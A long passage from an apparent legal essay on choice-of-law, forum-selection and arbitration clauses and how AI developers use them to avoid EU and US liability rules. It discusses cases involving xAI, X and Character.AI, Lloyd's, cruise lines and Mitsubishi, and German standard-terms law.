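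Article 5 sets a separate rule for defective products. The law of the country where the injured person lives applies if the product was on sale there. Otherwise, the applicable law is that of the place where the buyer acquired the product or where the damage occurred. The defendant can rely on its home law instead if it could not reasonably have foreseen sales in the country concerned. Fossati notes that this defence is weak for software that anyone in the world can download.

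Poesen gives the example of a foreign AI system that sets patients' doses of medicine in a hospital in an EU member state. If it injures a local patient, the law of that state applies under Article 5, including its version of the revised Product Liability Directive. He makes an exception where the parties have chosen the law of a country outside the Union. That exception is narrow because, under Article 14, the hospital and the supplier cannot make the choice for the patient. The directive also prohibits contract terms that exclude its protection.

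A Spanish court might not apply Article 5, because Spain is one of seven member states bound by a 1973 Hague convention on product liability that takes priority over Rome II. The convention also leads to Spanish law for a person who lives in Spain and is injured there. However, the drafters had physical products in mind, and it is uncertain whether the convention covers software. Henckel argues that it should, since people still design AI systems.

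When Rome II points to foreign law, Article 16 still lets a court apply the overriding mandatory provisions of its own country. The Court of Justice has set a high standard for these provisions too. In *Da Silva Martins* (2019), a driver had an accident in Spain and sued in Portugal, after Spain's one-year time limit had passed but within Portugal's three-year limit. The Court held that the Portuguese limit could override Spanish law only if a detailed analysis showed that it was important enough to justify departing from the law that would normally apply, so being more generous to victims is not enough by itself.

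Where the AI Act does not override the foreign law, it can still help a claimant. Article 17 of the Rome II Regulation requires courts to take account, as a matter of fact and where appropriate, of the safety rules in force at the place and time of the event that caused the liability. A judge could therefore treat the Act as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. But a developer might argue that the relevant event was a design decision in Texas, where the Act was not in force.

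### The European Parliament's draft rule

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed a regulation on liability for harm that AI systems caused in the Union. Operators of high-risk systems would have been liable even if they were not at fault, while operators of other systems would have been liable only if they were at fault. The regulation would also have voided any agreement between an operator and a victim that limited the victim's rights, whether they made it before or after the harm.

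The legal scholar Jan von Hein criticised the draft as a step backwards from Rome II, and Henckel largely agrees with him. The draft allowed no choice of law and had no special rule for defective products. A court could not have departed from the law of the place of harm when both parties lived in the same country, or when the case was plainly more closely connected to another country. Victims could also have lost out, because the new strict liability would not have applied if an AI system operated in Freiburg had injured somebody across the border in Basel, which is outside the Union.

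These are sound objections to the draft as a general choice-of-law rule. But its ban on contracting out would have prevented avoidance better than anything in Rome II, which relies on courts to identify overriding rules case by case. The ban was broader than necessary, though. A victim who settles after an accident knows what she is giving up, and it is hard to see why the law should void a fair settlement.

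The European Commission left the Parliament's choice-of-law rules out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed in September 2022. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and made it easier to prove that a company's fault had caused the harm. Member states would have written these rules into national law, so a victim could have used them only if Rome II led to the law of a member state. According to Fossati, the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement. It had also reported that January that it was difficult to assess whether Rome II needed special rules for AI. Rome II's general rules, adopted in 2007, therefore still apply.

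### State law in the United States

American courts have no equivalent of Rome I. For state-law claims, many follow section 187 of the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, a summary of legal principles that the American Law Institute published in 1971. Courts choose whether to adopt it, and some states have passed statutes that depart from it.

Under section 187, a court applies the chosen law to any point that the parties could have settled with a contract term, such as a delivery date. It normally applies the chosen law to other points too, with two exceptions. The first is when the chosen law has no substantial relationship to the parties or the deal and they had no other reasonable basis for choosing it. The second is when applying that law would conflict with a fundamental policy of another state that has a materially greater interest in the issue and whose law would have governed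 without the clause.

Suppose an AI laboratory based in Texas employs an engineer who lives and works in San Francisco. Her contract chooses Texas law and forbids her to join a competitor for a year. Texas enforces reasonable restrictions of this kind, but California voids nearly all of them. The first exception does not help her, because the laboratory's location gives Texas a substantial relationship to the contract. The second probably does, because California treats an employee's freedom to change jobs as a fundamental policy and its law would otherwise govern her employment.

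The Spanish employer would have a harder time if it sued the developer in an American court that followed section 187. Singapore has no connection with either company, but wanting neutral, well-developed commercial law may be a reasonable basis for choosing its law. To rely on a Spanish policy against the liability cap, the employer would have to show that Spanish law would have governed the licence without the governing-law clause, and the developer would argue that Texas law would have.

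Unlike Rome I, section 187 requires some reason for the choice of law, although a New York statute removes that requirement for most commercial contracts worth at least $250,000. Section 187 also lets an American court consider the policy of any state that meets the section's conditions, whereas Article 9 of Rome I lets a European court apply as overriding rules only those of its own country and, within limits, those of the place of performance. Whether either test applies depends on which court hears the case, so a company that also names a foreign court in its contract may avoid both.

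## Clauses that send disputes to a chosen court

Suppose the Texan developer's licence named the courts of Singapore instead of arbitrators, and the Spanish employer sued in Texas anyway. The Texas judge would first decide whether to keep the case. If she enforced the forum clause, a judge in Singapore would decide whether Singapore law governed the licence, and would very probably hold that it did.

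The Transnational Litigation Blog explains that a governing-law clause alone cannot displace a US federal statute, but if the contract also names a foreign court and an American judge enforces that choice of court, no American court will apply the statute.

The Supreme Court's leading decision on forum clauses, *The Bremen v. Zapata Off-Shore Co.* (1972), had a similar effect on a judge-made rule. A Houston company hired a German one to tow a drilling rig from Louisiana to Italy, under a contract that sent disputes to London and freed the German company from liability for damage to the rig. A storm damaged the rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and the Houston company sued in Florida. American courts might have voided the exemption, while English courts would probably have upheld it, so the choice of court probably settled who would pay for the damage. The Supreme Court still held that the forum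 clause bound the parties unless enforcing it would be unreasonable or would offend a strong public policy.

### Lloyd's investors and cruise passengers

In a 1985 arbitration case, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that it "would have little hesitation in condemning" an agreement whose forum and governing-law clauses together take away federal statutory remedies in advance. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, the Court has never refused to enforce a foreign forum clause on this ground, and lower courts have been reluctant to do so.

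The main test came in the 1990s from Lloyd's of London, an insurance market whose individual backers pledged their personal wealth, without limit, to pay claims. Many Americans joined under contracts that chose English law and courts. After asbestos and pollution claims caused enormous losses, some of the American backers sued in the United States, alleging that Lloyd's had sold them unregistered securities and concealed the coming losses. They could also rely on an anti-waiver rule in the federal securities statutes, which voids any contract term that binds an investor to waive compliance with those statutes.

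Several federal appeals courts enforced the English clauses anyway. Following *The Bremen*, they presumed that a forum clause in an international contract is valid, then asked whether a trial in England would leave the investors without adequate protection. They found that English law allowed claims for fraud and misrepresentation. Because the investors would keep a similar remedy, the courts concluded that the investors had waived nothing.

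English law did not match American law as closely as that reasoning suggests. Under the American statute, a buyer of an unregistered security can demand the money back without proving fraud, and English law offered no equivalent. In 1982 the British Parliament had also made Lloyd's immune from its members' damages claims unless it acted in bad faith. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Lloyd's in 1998. The dissenting judges objected that Congress had voided such waivers in plain words and made no exception for adequate foreign law. Their reading of the statute was better, but the majority had a reasonable point that these investors had chosen to join a London market that English authorities supervised.

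That point is weaker for a cruise passenger who boards in Florida. A federal statute forbids cruise lines from using contracts to limit their liability for negligently injuring or killing passengers on voyages that call at American ports. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, has nonetheless enforced tickets that name Italian courts, even where, as the blog puts it, "it seems clear" that Italian law and its limits on liability would follow. A passenger who could defeat a liability cap in Miami may therefore have to accept one in Italy because of a ticket the cruise line wrote, though the cruise line can answer that the forum clause itself does not limit liability.

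The Second Circuit, in New York, took a similar approach to a workplace discrimination claim in 2014. An American employee of Bloomberg in London had a contract that chose English law and English courts. He argued that English law protected him less than the American statutes did, but the court ruled that he had to sue in England.

The same reasoning works between American states. California voids contract terms that waive a jury trial before a dispute arises. Yet Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds That a Forum Selection Clause Is Enforceable* describes a 2025 ruling that held a shareholder to a clause in the company's charter that did not mention juries but sent claims to a Delaware court that has none.

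All these rulings require a judge to predict, at the start of a case, what a foreign court will do. After the case leaves her court, she rarely learns whether she was right. She could reduce the risk by dismissing the case only if the defendant promises not to rely on a lower cap abroad.

New rights against AI developers would strain the reasoning further. If Congress gave rejected job applicants a claim against the developers of ranking software and barred the applicants from waiving it, few other countries would offer a comparable claim. An American court should keep the case under the logic of the Lloyd's cases, but the cruise cases suggest that it might not.

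### X moves its disputes to Texas

So far, AI disputes over forum clauses have mostly involved Elon Musk's companies and two states, California and Texas. Musk's company xAI develops Grok, a chatbot built into his social network X. Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) reports that X replaced a clause naming California courts in November 2024, two months after moving its headquarters to Bastrop, Texas. The new clause requires users to sue in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas or the state courts of Tarrant County. Neither the district nor the county includes Bastrop, which is more than 200 miles from Fort Worth, the Tarrant County seat.

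Most companies choose courts near their offices, and X has not explained why it did otherwise. In *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex* (Nolan, 2026), *Fortune* reports that Republican presidents appointed ten of the district's eleven active judges, and that the division where a plaintiff files determines which judge gets the case. One of those judges, Reed O'Connor, has owned shares in Musk's company Tesla.

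The blog argues that a court should refuse to enforce the clause if X admitted choosing it to get sympathetic judges. X is unlikely to admit that, and under the blog's approach any plausible alternative reason, such as lawyers based in Dallas, would be enough to enforce it. The blog's concern is that American judges would damage the legal system if they began treating judges in other states as biased. That concern is fair, but a competent lawyer could always avoid the exception.

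### Users who knew about the terms

Under a 2013 Supreme Court decision, *Atlantic Marine*, a federal court must normally transfer a case to the American court that a valid clause names. The court no longer considers the plaintiff's own convenience. X has won several cases on this basis.

Eliza Labs, which makes software for AI agents, sued X in California under antitrust law. MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025) reports that the judge enforced the clause in X's terms sending disputes to Texas, because Eliza Labs had not shown the "grave inconvenience" needed to escape it. Eliza Labs had conceded that it had seen the terms. Two months after the transfer, the Texas court permanently dismissed the claims at Eliza Labs' request. A settlement or the change of court could equally explain that request.

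An unfairness argument also failed in *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp., et al* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected a user's claim that the clause was one-sided and unconscionable, because he had not explained which terms made it so. He also had not filed an opposition to the transfer.

In October 2026 a federal court in New York transferred a suit that Chen, who had no lawyer, had brought over the closure of his X account. When he joined, a link to the terms appeared near the "Create My Account" button. In October 2024 he also clicked "Got It" on a pop-up announcing the terms that contained the Texas clause, and the court held that this gave him reasonable notice. In *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) doubts that clicking "Got it" amounts to accepting an offer and suspects that X's argument might have fared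 worse against a competent lawyer.

The influencer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York in January 2026, alleging that Grok had made sexualised images of her, including some that depicted her as a minor. She argued that X's terms did not apply because her claim concerned images made without her consent, not her own use of the platform. This was a good argument about the scope of the clause choosing a court, but the judge enforced the clause in June, after she had conceded seeing the terms. In July the judge refused to delay the transfer while she petitioned an appeals court, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

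Meanwhile xAI had sued St. Clair in Texas for breaking the terms by going to court in New York. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) quotes her calling that suit "jurisdictional bullying". Judge O'Connor, who has the case, issued a ruling on 20 October 2026, so the position may have changed since those filings. Even if such a suit fails, the threat of one makes it riskier for a user to test whether the clause covers her claim.

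### Users who never noticed them

Austin Skaggs asked Grok about his finances and health. In May 2026 he brought a class action in California, alleging that xAI had disclosed users' queries to third parties in breach of federal and California privacy law. xAI asked for a transfer, citing two versions of its terms that both sent disputes to courts in Texas.

PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026) describes the sign-up page. Four buttons let users open an account with X, email, Apple or Google. Below them were a line for people who already had an account, an empty space and, at the bottom, a notice in grey type that anyone continuing agreed to the terms. On the chat page, the query box was in the top third of the screen and the notice was again at the bottom.

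Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused the transfer on 13 August. Both sides agreed that the case belonged in Texas if Skaggs had accepted the terms, according to Goldman's *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*. The judge accepted that somebody who opens an optional account and shares sensitive information should expect some terms to apply, but the company still had to present them conspicuously. xAI called the notice a prominent banner, and she replied that calling it one "does not make it so". A new user would pick one button and have no reason to read further, and the links were white, like other text on the page.

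xAI lost again in October, this time over an arbitration clause. Devin Rose says he paid $30 for what he thought was one month of SuperGrok, the paid version of the chatbot, but could not find a workable way to cancel, and that xAI charged him for three more months (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration*, 2026). The company argued that he had agreed to arbitrate when he opened a free account in March 2025. Judge Noël Wise, who had sent Trupia to Texas in February, found the notice too easy to miss, for much the same reasons as in *Skaggs*.

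Neither judge held that it was wrong to send Californian users to Texas or to arbitration, so xAI can fix the problem by redesigning a page. Rob Freund, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, recommends moving the notice up, enlarging it and giving the links a different colour. A compulsory checkbox would have avoided the argument. Goldman calls the changes "trivially easy to implement".

A case against CaringBridge, a website where ill people share news with family and friends, suggests what would follow. The plaintiff alleged that the site passed health information to advertisers, and she relied on some of the same privacy statutes as Skaggs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Buried Forum Selection Clause Sends CIPA Class Action to Minnesota* (2025) reports that the court sent the case to Minnesota.

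Even with a new page, people who joined through the old one would have to accept the terms again, and Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" about updates. Terms accepted by checkbox can also be unenforceable if the company keeps too much freedom to change them. In August 2026 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause against tenants who had ticked a box before paying rent online. The operator could rewrite the clause at any time without telling them, so its own promise to arbitrate had no legal value under Maryland law.

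### The woman who was not a user

KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes a class action in San José by four people who allege that Grok produced sexualised deepfakes of them. Three of them use X. The fourth does not, so no sign-up page could bind that plaintiff. xAI argued that the three users had each clicked "Got it" twice and kept using the site. Their lawyers answered that xAI had produced no screenshot of the page on which they signed up, and that one of them had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind users to later changes.

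The fourth plaintiff, a woman from South Carolina, alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. Nobody claims that she uses X. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that in late September the judge refused to transfer or pause the case. Any of the plaintiffs' objections could support that ruling, but better record-keeping would defeat only the three users' objections.

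The applicant in Madrid, who likewise agreed to nothing, is in the same position towards the Texan developer as this woman is towards xAI.

### From Texas to Singapore

All these disputes concern which American court should hear a case, so they offer only limited evidence about avoiding AI rules. A federal judge in Fort Worth applies the same federal privacy statute as one in San José. Skaggs's California claims would have been less secure, because *Atlantic Marine* also held that the first court's choice-of-law rules no longer apply once a case is transferred under a forum clause. The Texas judge would have used Texas rules to decide whether California law applied. If the clause had named Singapore, the federal claim would have been at risk too.

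An American judge would apply much the same notice rules to decide whether a user had agreed to a clause naming a foreign court, such as one in Singapore. If she had, the same strong presumption in favour of enforcing the clause would apply.

A forum clause can also restrain the company that wrote it. The campaign group Media Matters used X's forum clause to obtain an injunction in California against X's lawsuits abroad. In its *Order Denying Motion to Stay Pending Appeal* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to suspend the injunction during X's appeal, reasoning that holding private parties to their own clause did not seriously intrude on foreign courts.

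### European consumers can sue at home

The EU's Brussels I bis Regulation of 2012, which determines which courts in the Union can hear civil cases, gives consumers rights that they cannot sign away in advance. A better sign-up page would therefore not help a company send them to a foreign court. Under Article 18, the woman in Seville from the previous section, who subscribes to a Texan company's chatbot, can sue the company in Seville even though it is based outside the Union, and the company can sue her only in Spain.

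Article 19 allows the parties to depart from this in three situations. They can agree on another court after the dispute has arisen, or the clause can give the consumer additional courts to choose from. They can also choose the courts of a member state in which both of them live when they sign. A clause that forces her to sue in Texas meets none of these conditions, so it has no legal force under Article 25. She can still sue in Seville, even if the clause was prominent and she ticked a box to accept it.

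Under Article 17, the answer depends instead on whether she is acting outside her trade or profession and whether the company directs its business to Spain. In 2010, the European Court of Justice applied an earlier version of these rules to a sea voyage. An Austrian, Peter Pammer, had booked a trip on a freighter from Trieste to the Far East through a German company, and complained that the ship lacked facilities the company had promised. The rules exclude ordinary transport contracts but cover packages, and the court held that a voyage with accommodation at an inclusive price is a package. He could therefore sue in Austria if the company had directed its business there, whereas an American passenger with an Italian forum clause may have to sue in Italy.

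The protection has limits. In 2018 the court held that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems could sue Facebook in Vienna over his own account, but could not add claims that other users had assigned to him. A privacy case like Skaggs's, with thousands of small losses, would be difficult to bring that way. The company might also have no assets in the Union from which the Seville subscriber could collect a judgment.

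Businesses have no such right to sue at home. When they choose the courts of a member state, Article 25 normally requires an agreement in writing or in an electronic form that both sides can keep. In 2015 the court held that a car dealer had met this requirement by ticking a box to accept a seller's terms, because he could have saved and printed them. If the Spanish employer's licence named the courts of Texas, Article 25 would not apply, but Spanish law would normally require the judge in Madrid to decline the case. If the licence named Singapore's courts, a Hague convention would usually lead to the same result. American courts generally refuse to apply other countries' public laws, so a judge in Texas would be unlikely to apply the AI Act directly.

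The employer's best argument for keeping the case in Madrid may be a German ruling from 2012. A sales agent working in Germany had a contract that chose the law and courts of Virginia, which would have denied him the payment that *Ingmar* guarantees to agents in Europe. Germany's Federal Court of Justice let him sue in Germany because the two clauses together would have defeated a mandatory European rule. American courts could have reasoned the same way about the cruise tickets. But the employer would still need a mandatory rule that gave it a claim, and the AI Act contains none that would remove the liability cap.

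The applicant has an easier route to a Spanish court. She can sue the employer in Spain because it is based there. The developer is outside the Union and has no contract with her, so Spain's own jurisdiction rules apply, and these let Spanish courts hear a claim over a harmful event that occurred in Spain. The forum clause in the licence does not bind her or the judge.

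## Arbitration and the choice of seat

The Texan developer's licence sends disputes with the Spanish employer to arbitration seated in Singapore rather than to a court. If the employer sued in Madrid to get its money back, the developer could ask the judge to refer the case to arbitration. Under the New York Convention, a 1958 United Nations treaty, the judge would have to do so unless the arbitration agreement was void, inoperative or impossible to perform.

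### From the clause to the award

The employer would start by sending notice to the developer and to the institution administering the case, such as SIAC. If the licence provides for three arbitrators, each company usually nominates one, and the institution or the two nominees choose a third to preside. The employer might nominate a Spanish professor who knows the AI Act, and the developer a commercial lawyer known for holding companies to their contracts. Consumers tend to have less say in choosing an arbitrator. ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Terms of Service* reproduces a clause under which JAMS, a private American arbitration company, administers claims against the chatbot maker Character.AI and selects the arbitrator.

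The arbitrators apply the law that the parties chose. Singapore and many other countries base their arbitration statutes on a United Nations model law, which lets parties choose a country's law or other "rules of law", such as a non-binding international code. The parties can also authorise the arbitrators to decide by what seems fair. According to *Clauses in Conflict* (2005), the American Arbitration Association's standard clause, then the most commonly used, does not expressly require the arbitrator to apply substantive law.

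Courts at the seat can appoint an arbitrator if one side refuses to, remove a biased one, and annul an award for serious faults, such as denying a party a hearing. They do not normally rehear the case or correct mistakes of law. England allows appeals on points of law, but the parties can exclude them, and they cover only English law, according to *AGB-Reform und Rechtsflucht* (Sommerfeld 2021), a German study of companies that avoid their country's rules on standard contract terms. A party therefore could not appeal on the ground that an arbitrator in London had misread the EU's AI Act.

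The choice of seat also determines whose public policy can lead to annulment. If the companies had chosen Madrid, a Spanish court could annul an award that offended Spanish public policy. With the seat in Singapore, only a Singapore court can annul the award, and it would apply Singapore's public policy.

### Arbitrators have no state of their own

If the licence released the developer from its duty to supply instructions for use, a Spanish judge would have good reason to ignore the release. But arbitrators get their authority from the contract, so they could apply Singapore law instead of the European rule and uphold the release.

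Scholars have long disagreed about whether arbitrators should apply the mandatory rules of a law that the parties excluded. Arbitrators who do so risk going beyond what the parties hired them to do. In a 1986 article on mandatory rules in international arbitration, the French scholar Pierre Mayer accepted that arbitrators are not the guardians of any state's policies, but thought they should still take mandatory rules seriously for the sake of arbitration itself. States let arbitrators hear disputes that touch on public interests, and might stop if arbitration became a way to avoid the law.

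Mayer's argument appeals to the profession's long-term interest, but an arbitrator who wants another appointment has a more immediate reason to please the companies that write the clauses. Guzman (2000), in *Arbitrator Liability*, proposed the harsher remedy of letting the losing party sue an arbitrator who ignored a mandatory rule. That would change the incentive, but it would also give every loser a reason to start a second case, and arbitrators might protect themselves by applying the rules of any country with a plausible claim. English and American law largely protect arbitrators from such suits.

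Arbitrators also have a practical reason to consider the rules of countries where the winner may need to collect, because a court there can refuse to enforce an award that violates its public policy. This gives the employer little protection if it loses, since the developer may then have nothing to collect.

Sommerfeld describes a case that shows how much freedom arbitrators have. A Swiss company and an Asian company negotiated a contract expecting English law to govern it, but switched to Swiss law at the last moment because the Swiss company insisted. The sole arbitrator, Pierre Tercier, interpreted an article of the Swiss Code of Obligations contrary to the settled case law of Switzerland's highest court. He said a judge could not have done that, but neither company challenged the award.

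### A car dealer's antitrust claim

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Mitsubishi Motors Corp. v. Soler Chrysler-Plymouth, Inc.* (1985). In 1979 Soler, a car dealer in Puerto Rico, signed a sales agreement with the Japanese manufacturer Mitsubishi and a Swiss subsidiary of Chrysler. Swiss law governed the agreement, and most disputes between Soler and Mitsubishi over sales had to go to arbitration in Japan.

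Soler sold so many cars at first that the two companies raised its minimum sales target. When the market weakened in 1981, Soler tried to send surplus cars to the continental United States and Latin America. The companies refused permission, partly because cars built for Puerto Rico had no heaters or defoggers. Mitsubishi then held back 966 vehicles and asked a federal court to order arbitration. Soler replied that the companies had conspired to divide up markets, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. It also said they had refused to supply the heaters and defoggers it needed to sell the cars elsewhere.

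Since 1968 federal appeals courts had refused to send antitrust claims to arbitration, reasoning that private plaintiffs, who can win triple damages, help the state enforce the law. The Supreme Court sent Soler's claim to arbitration by five votes to three. It held that a party keeps its rights under the statute when it agrees to arbitrate instead of going to court. The tribunal in Japan consisted of three Japanese lawyers, one of whom had trained in American law and written about Japanese antitrust law. The majority acknowledged that the tribunal "owes no prior allegiance to the legal norms of particular states". But it said the tribunal had to carry out the parties' intentions, and should therefore decide American antitrust claims under American law if the parties had agreed to submit them.

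The Swiss law clause could have undermined that reasoning. The US government warned that the arbitrators might read it as replacing American law entirely. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which runs a large arbitration court in Paris, called this conceivable but unlikely. Mitsubishi's lawyer then conceded that American law applied to the antitrust claims, so the Court did not need to decide how the clause should be read. In a footnote, it warned against *prospective waiver*, which means giving up a statutory remedy before any dispute arises.

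The majority also promised that American courts, when asked to enforce the award, could check that the arbitrators had considered the antitrust claims "and actually decided them". That check is light, and it happens only if someone needs an American court. A company that defeats a claim in Japan and is owed nothing has no award to enforce, so the loser would have to bring the matter back to court. Soler's arbitration had apparently stalled in September 1984, when the dealer filed for bankruptcy protection.

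Puerto Rico tried to protect its dealers with a statute voiding clauses that forced them to arbitrate abroad or under foreign law. The appeals court held that the federal arbitration statute overrode it, and Soler, the dealer in the case, did not contest this in the Supreme Court. A state that banned such clauses in AI contracts would face the same objection.

Later courts have disagreed about when to apply the footnote. In 2009 the Eleventh Circuit refused to send a cruise-ship worker's wage claim to arbitration in the Philippines under Panamanian law. Two years later it sent an injured seaman to arbitration in Nicaragua under Bahamian law, holding that he could raise his objection only after an award. The earlier ruling makes more sense where the contract plainly excludes the statute, because a worker who must first lose abroad may never get to raise the objection. Other appeals courts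 have refused to enforce payday lenders' arbitration clauses that excluded all American law.

In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the US Supreme Court narrowly read its earlier warning against arbitration clauses that waive the right to pursue statutory remedies, calling it dictum, a remark not needed to decide the case. Merchants who had agreed to arbitrate individually wanted to bring an antitrust claim as a group, because the expert evidence would cost each of them far more than they could recover alone. The Court held that they still had the right to pursue the remedy, even if doing so was not worth the expense. Thousands of people who each lost a small amount because of the same faulty AI system could likewise be left with individual claims that cost too much to pursue.

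### Two German companies and a liability cap

Germany's law on standard terms protects businesses as well as consumers. It voids terms that put the other side at an unreasonable disadvantage, and limits on liability often fail that test. Pollmann's *Escaping German standard terms law* (July 2026) examines whether companies can avoid these rules in a purely domestic contract.

Suppose a developer in Munich licenses diagnostic software to a hospital in Hamburg on standard terms that cap the developer's liability, even for gross negligence. Discussing the cap at length would probably not make it enforceable, because German courts generally treat a term as individually negotiated only if its wording changed.

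If the dispute goes to court, the developer cannot avoid the German rules on standard terms. Rome I lets the parties choose a country's law only as it stands, so they cannot choose German law without those rules. They can choose English law, but because everything else about the deal is German, Article 3(3) keeps the German rules in force. An English court would have to reach the same result, because the United Kingdom kept Rome I as domestic law after Brexit.

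Arbitration looks more promising. Germany's arbitration statute lets parties choose "legislative provisions", which seems to allow German law minus the unwanted rules. The companies could also choose English law as a whole. Pollmann finds four obstacles:

1. Rome I may bind arbitrators. Most scholars think that the German arbitration statute applies instead, but a minority argue that Rome I exempts only the arbitration agreement and not the rest of the contract. The European Court of Justice has not settled the point. If the minority is right, German rules on standard terms survive under either choice of law.

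2. Even if Rome I does not bind arbitrators, several scholars see Article 3(3) as an example of a general principle that domestic mandatory rules apply to domestic disputes. That would also defeat both plans.

3. The arbitration agreement may itself be an invalid standard term. A German court tests its validity under the national law that the parties chose for it, or under German law if they chose none. The parties cannot remove the rules on standard terms from German law at this stage, though they could presumably subject the arbitration agreement to English law.

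4. German law without those rules would still contain the Civil Code's general provisions on good faith and public morals. German courts had developed their strict control of standard terms from these provisions before the legislature wrote it into a statute. Pollmann therefore expects arbitrators to reach equally strict results, although some other scholars expect gentler ones. English law as a whole avoids this problem, because it brings its own controls.

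Pollmann concludes that only English law combined with arbitration has real prospects, and that even this is uncertain. But his analysis concerns what arbitrators ought to decide. Sommerfeld also asks what happens if they decide wrongly, and finds that neither German nor English courts would refuse to uphold an award merely because the tribunal had ignored Article 3(3). Armbrüster (2022), reviewing her book in *Sommerfeld, Antonia, AGB-Reform und Rechtsflucht*, agrees that public policy is ultimately the only limit. The hospital might therefore have the better legal argument but find no court that would act on it. An arbitrator who took a lenient view of good faith could even uphold the developer's choice of German law without its rules on standard terms.

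### Few German companies seem to leave

German business groups have long argued that the rules on standard terms drive companies to choose foreign law. Sommerfeld tested this claim against several surveys, mainly one that Lars Leuschner and Frederik Meyer conducted for the German justice ministry in 2014. They sent out 30,000 questionnaires and received 1,220 complete replies from companies.

About 75 per cent of the companies said they never chose foreign law in domestic contracts to avoid the rules, and 5 per cent said they rarely did. Only 4 per cent did so at least occasionally, and the rest could not say. Among companies with more than 2,000 employees, about 12 per cent did so at least occasionally. In cross-border deals, 17 per cent of companies said that foreign partners at least occasionally rejected German law because of these rules.

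Of the 193 arbitration specialists who replied, by contrast, 55 per cent thought that the rules deterred parties from choosing German law in cross-border contracts, or probably did. Sommerfeld gives more weight to the companies' answers because companies make the choice, and concludes that the rules are not the only or the decisive reason for leaving German law. Familiarity, language and neutrality also matter. Swiss law is a popular alternative even though its controls on liability caps are much like Germany's, which suggests that many companies do not study the law they choose very closely.

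Only about 4 per cent of the questionnaires came back complete, so the figures are rough. The question about domestic contracts would also have missed companies that kept German law but relied on a lenient arbitrator. Even so, companies use this escape route much less than the law allows. AI developers might use it more, because a large developer can use one clause with thousands of customers, and the biggest companies in the survey were the most likely to opt out of German law.

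### Families against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to AI-generated characters. In December 2024 two families sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Texas, alleging that the chatbots had seriously harmed their children. One of the mothers, A.F., told a US Senate subcommittee that the app had exposed her autistic teenage son to sexual exploitation and encouraged him to hurt himself (*Testimony of A.F.*, 2025). She said he was living in a residential treatment centre.

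In March 2025 Google and the founders asked the court to send the case to arbitration. They argued that Character.AI's terms bound the parents, who had not signed them, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025) reports the families' reply that the company had "buried" the clause and could not enforce it against children. The families nonetheless agreed to let an arbitrator decide whether it was enforceable, saying that the defendants' tactics left them no practical choice.

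A.F. testified that the company relied on a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. She said the company threatened years of appeals if the family refused to arbitrate, then declined to take part after the family filed. The company had an interest in disputing her account.

The arbitrator sided with one of the families, finding that their child's claims fell outside the arbitration clause. Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025) reports that the family told the court of a partial award on 1 October. On 21 October, Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reported that a magistrate judge had let the child's claims proceed. The family could therefore still pursue the claims in court, but the dispute over arbitration took up much of the year.

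Contracts with minors are a weak basis for arbitration because American law generally lets minors cancel them. Haynes Boone's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2025) reports that in September 2025 another judge in the same Texas district refused to order arbitration of an injury claim over a camera drone, because the minor who had accepted the app's terms had validly cancelled the agreement.

Other courts have been less helpful to children. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025) describes a claim by a minor who played the mobile game Coin Master and tried to cancel all her contracts with its maker. The judge held that an arbitrator had to decide whether the cancellation was effective, because she had not specifically cancelled the provision giving the arbitrator that power. The National Law Review reports a case about an online platform in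 which a court bound a minor through her parents, who had created and supervised her accounts. A child's rights can therefore depend on who set up the account and how carefully a lawyer worded the cancellation.

### A Spanish phone contract

European consumers have stronger protection. Elisa Mostaza Claro's mobile phone contract in Spain had an arbitration clause. When she left before the minimum period ended, the phone company began arbitration. She argued the merits without objecting to the clause, and lost. She then asked a court in Madrid to annul the award because the clause was unfair.

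In 2006 the European Court of Justice held that a national court had to annul an arbitration award if the arbitration clause was unfair, even though the consumer had raised the point late. Under the EU's 1993 directive, unfair contract terms do not bind consumers, and the Court reasoned that this protection would fail if it depended on consumers knowing their rights. Spanish law now goes further, because an arbitration agreement signed before a dispute binds the business but not the consumer.

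The woman in Seville who subscribes to a Texan company's chatbot could therefore ignore an arbitration clause and sue at home. If the company won an award against her in Texas, a Spanish court could not annul it, but could refuse to enforce it. The directive does not help the Spanish employer, which is not a consumer.

### What stays confidential

Nobody knows how often arbitrators ignore mandatory rules. Sommerfeld could not establish how they treat German standard terms, because many awards are unpublished and many cases settle. Published awards can also be ambiguous. In 2001 an ICC tribunal upheld a clause limiting liability to 5 per cent of the order's value, because it found that the parties had negotiated the clause. Sommerfeld sees no sign that the tribunal applied a more lenient test than German courts do, but the arbitration scholar Klaus Peter Berger reads the award as a decision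 not to follow those courts.

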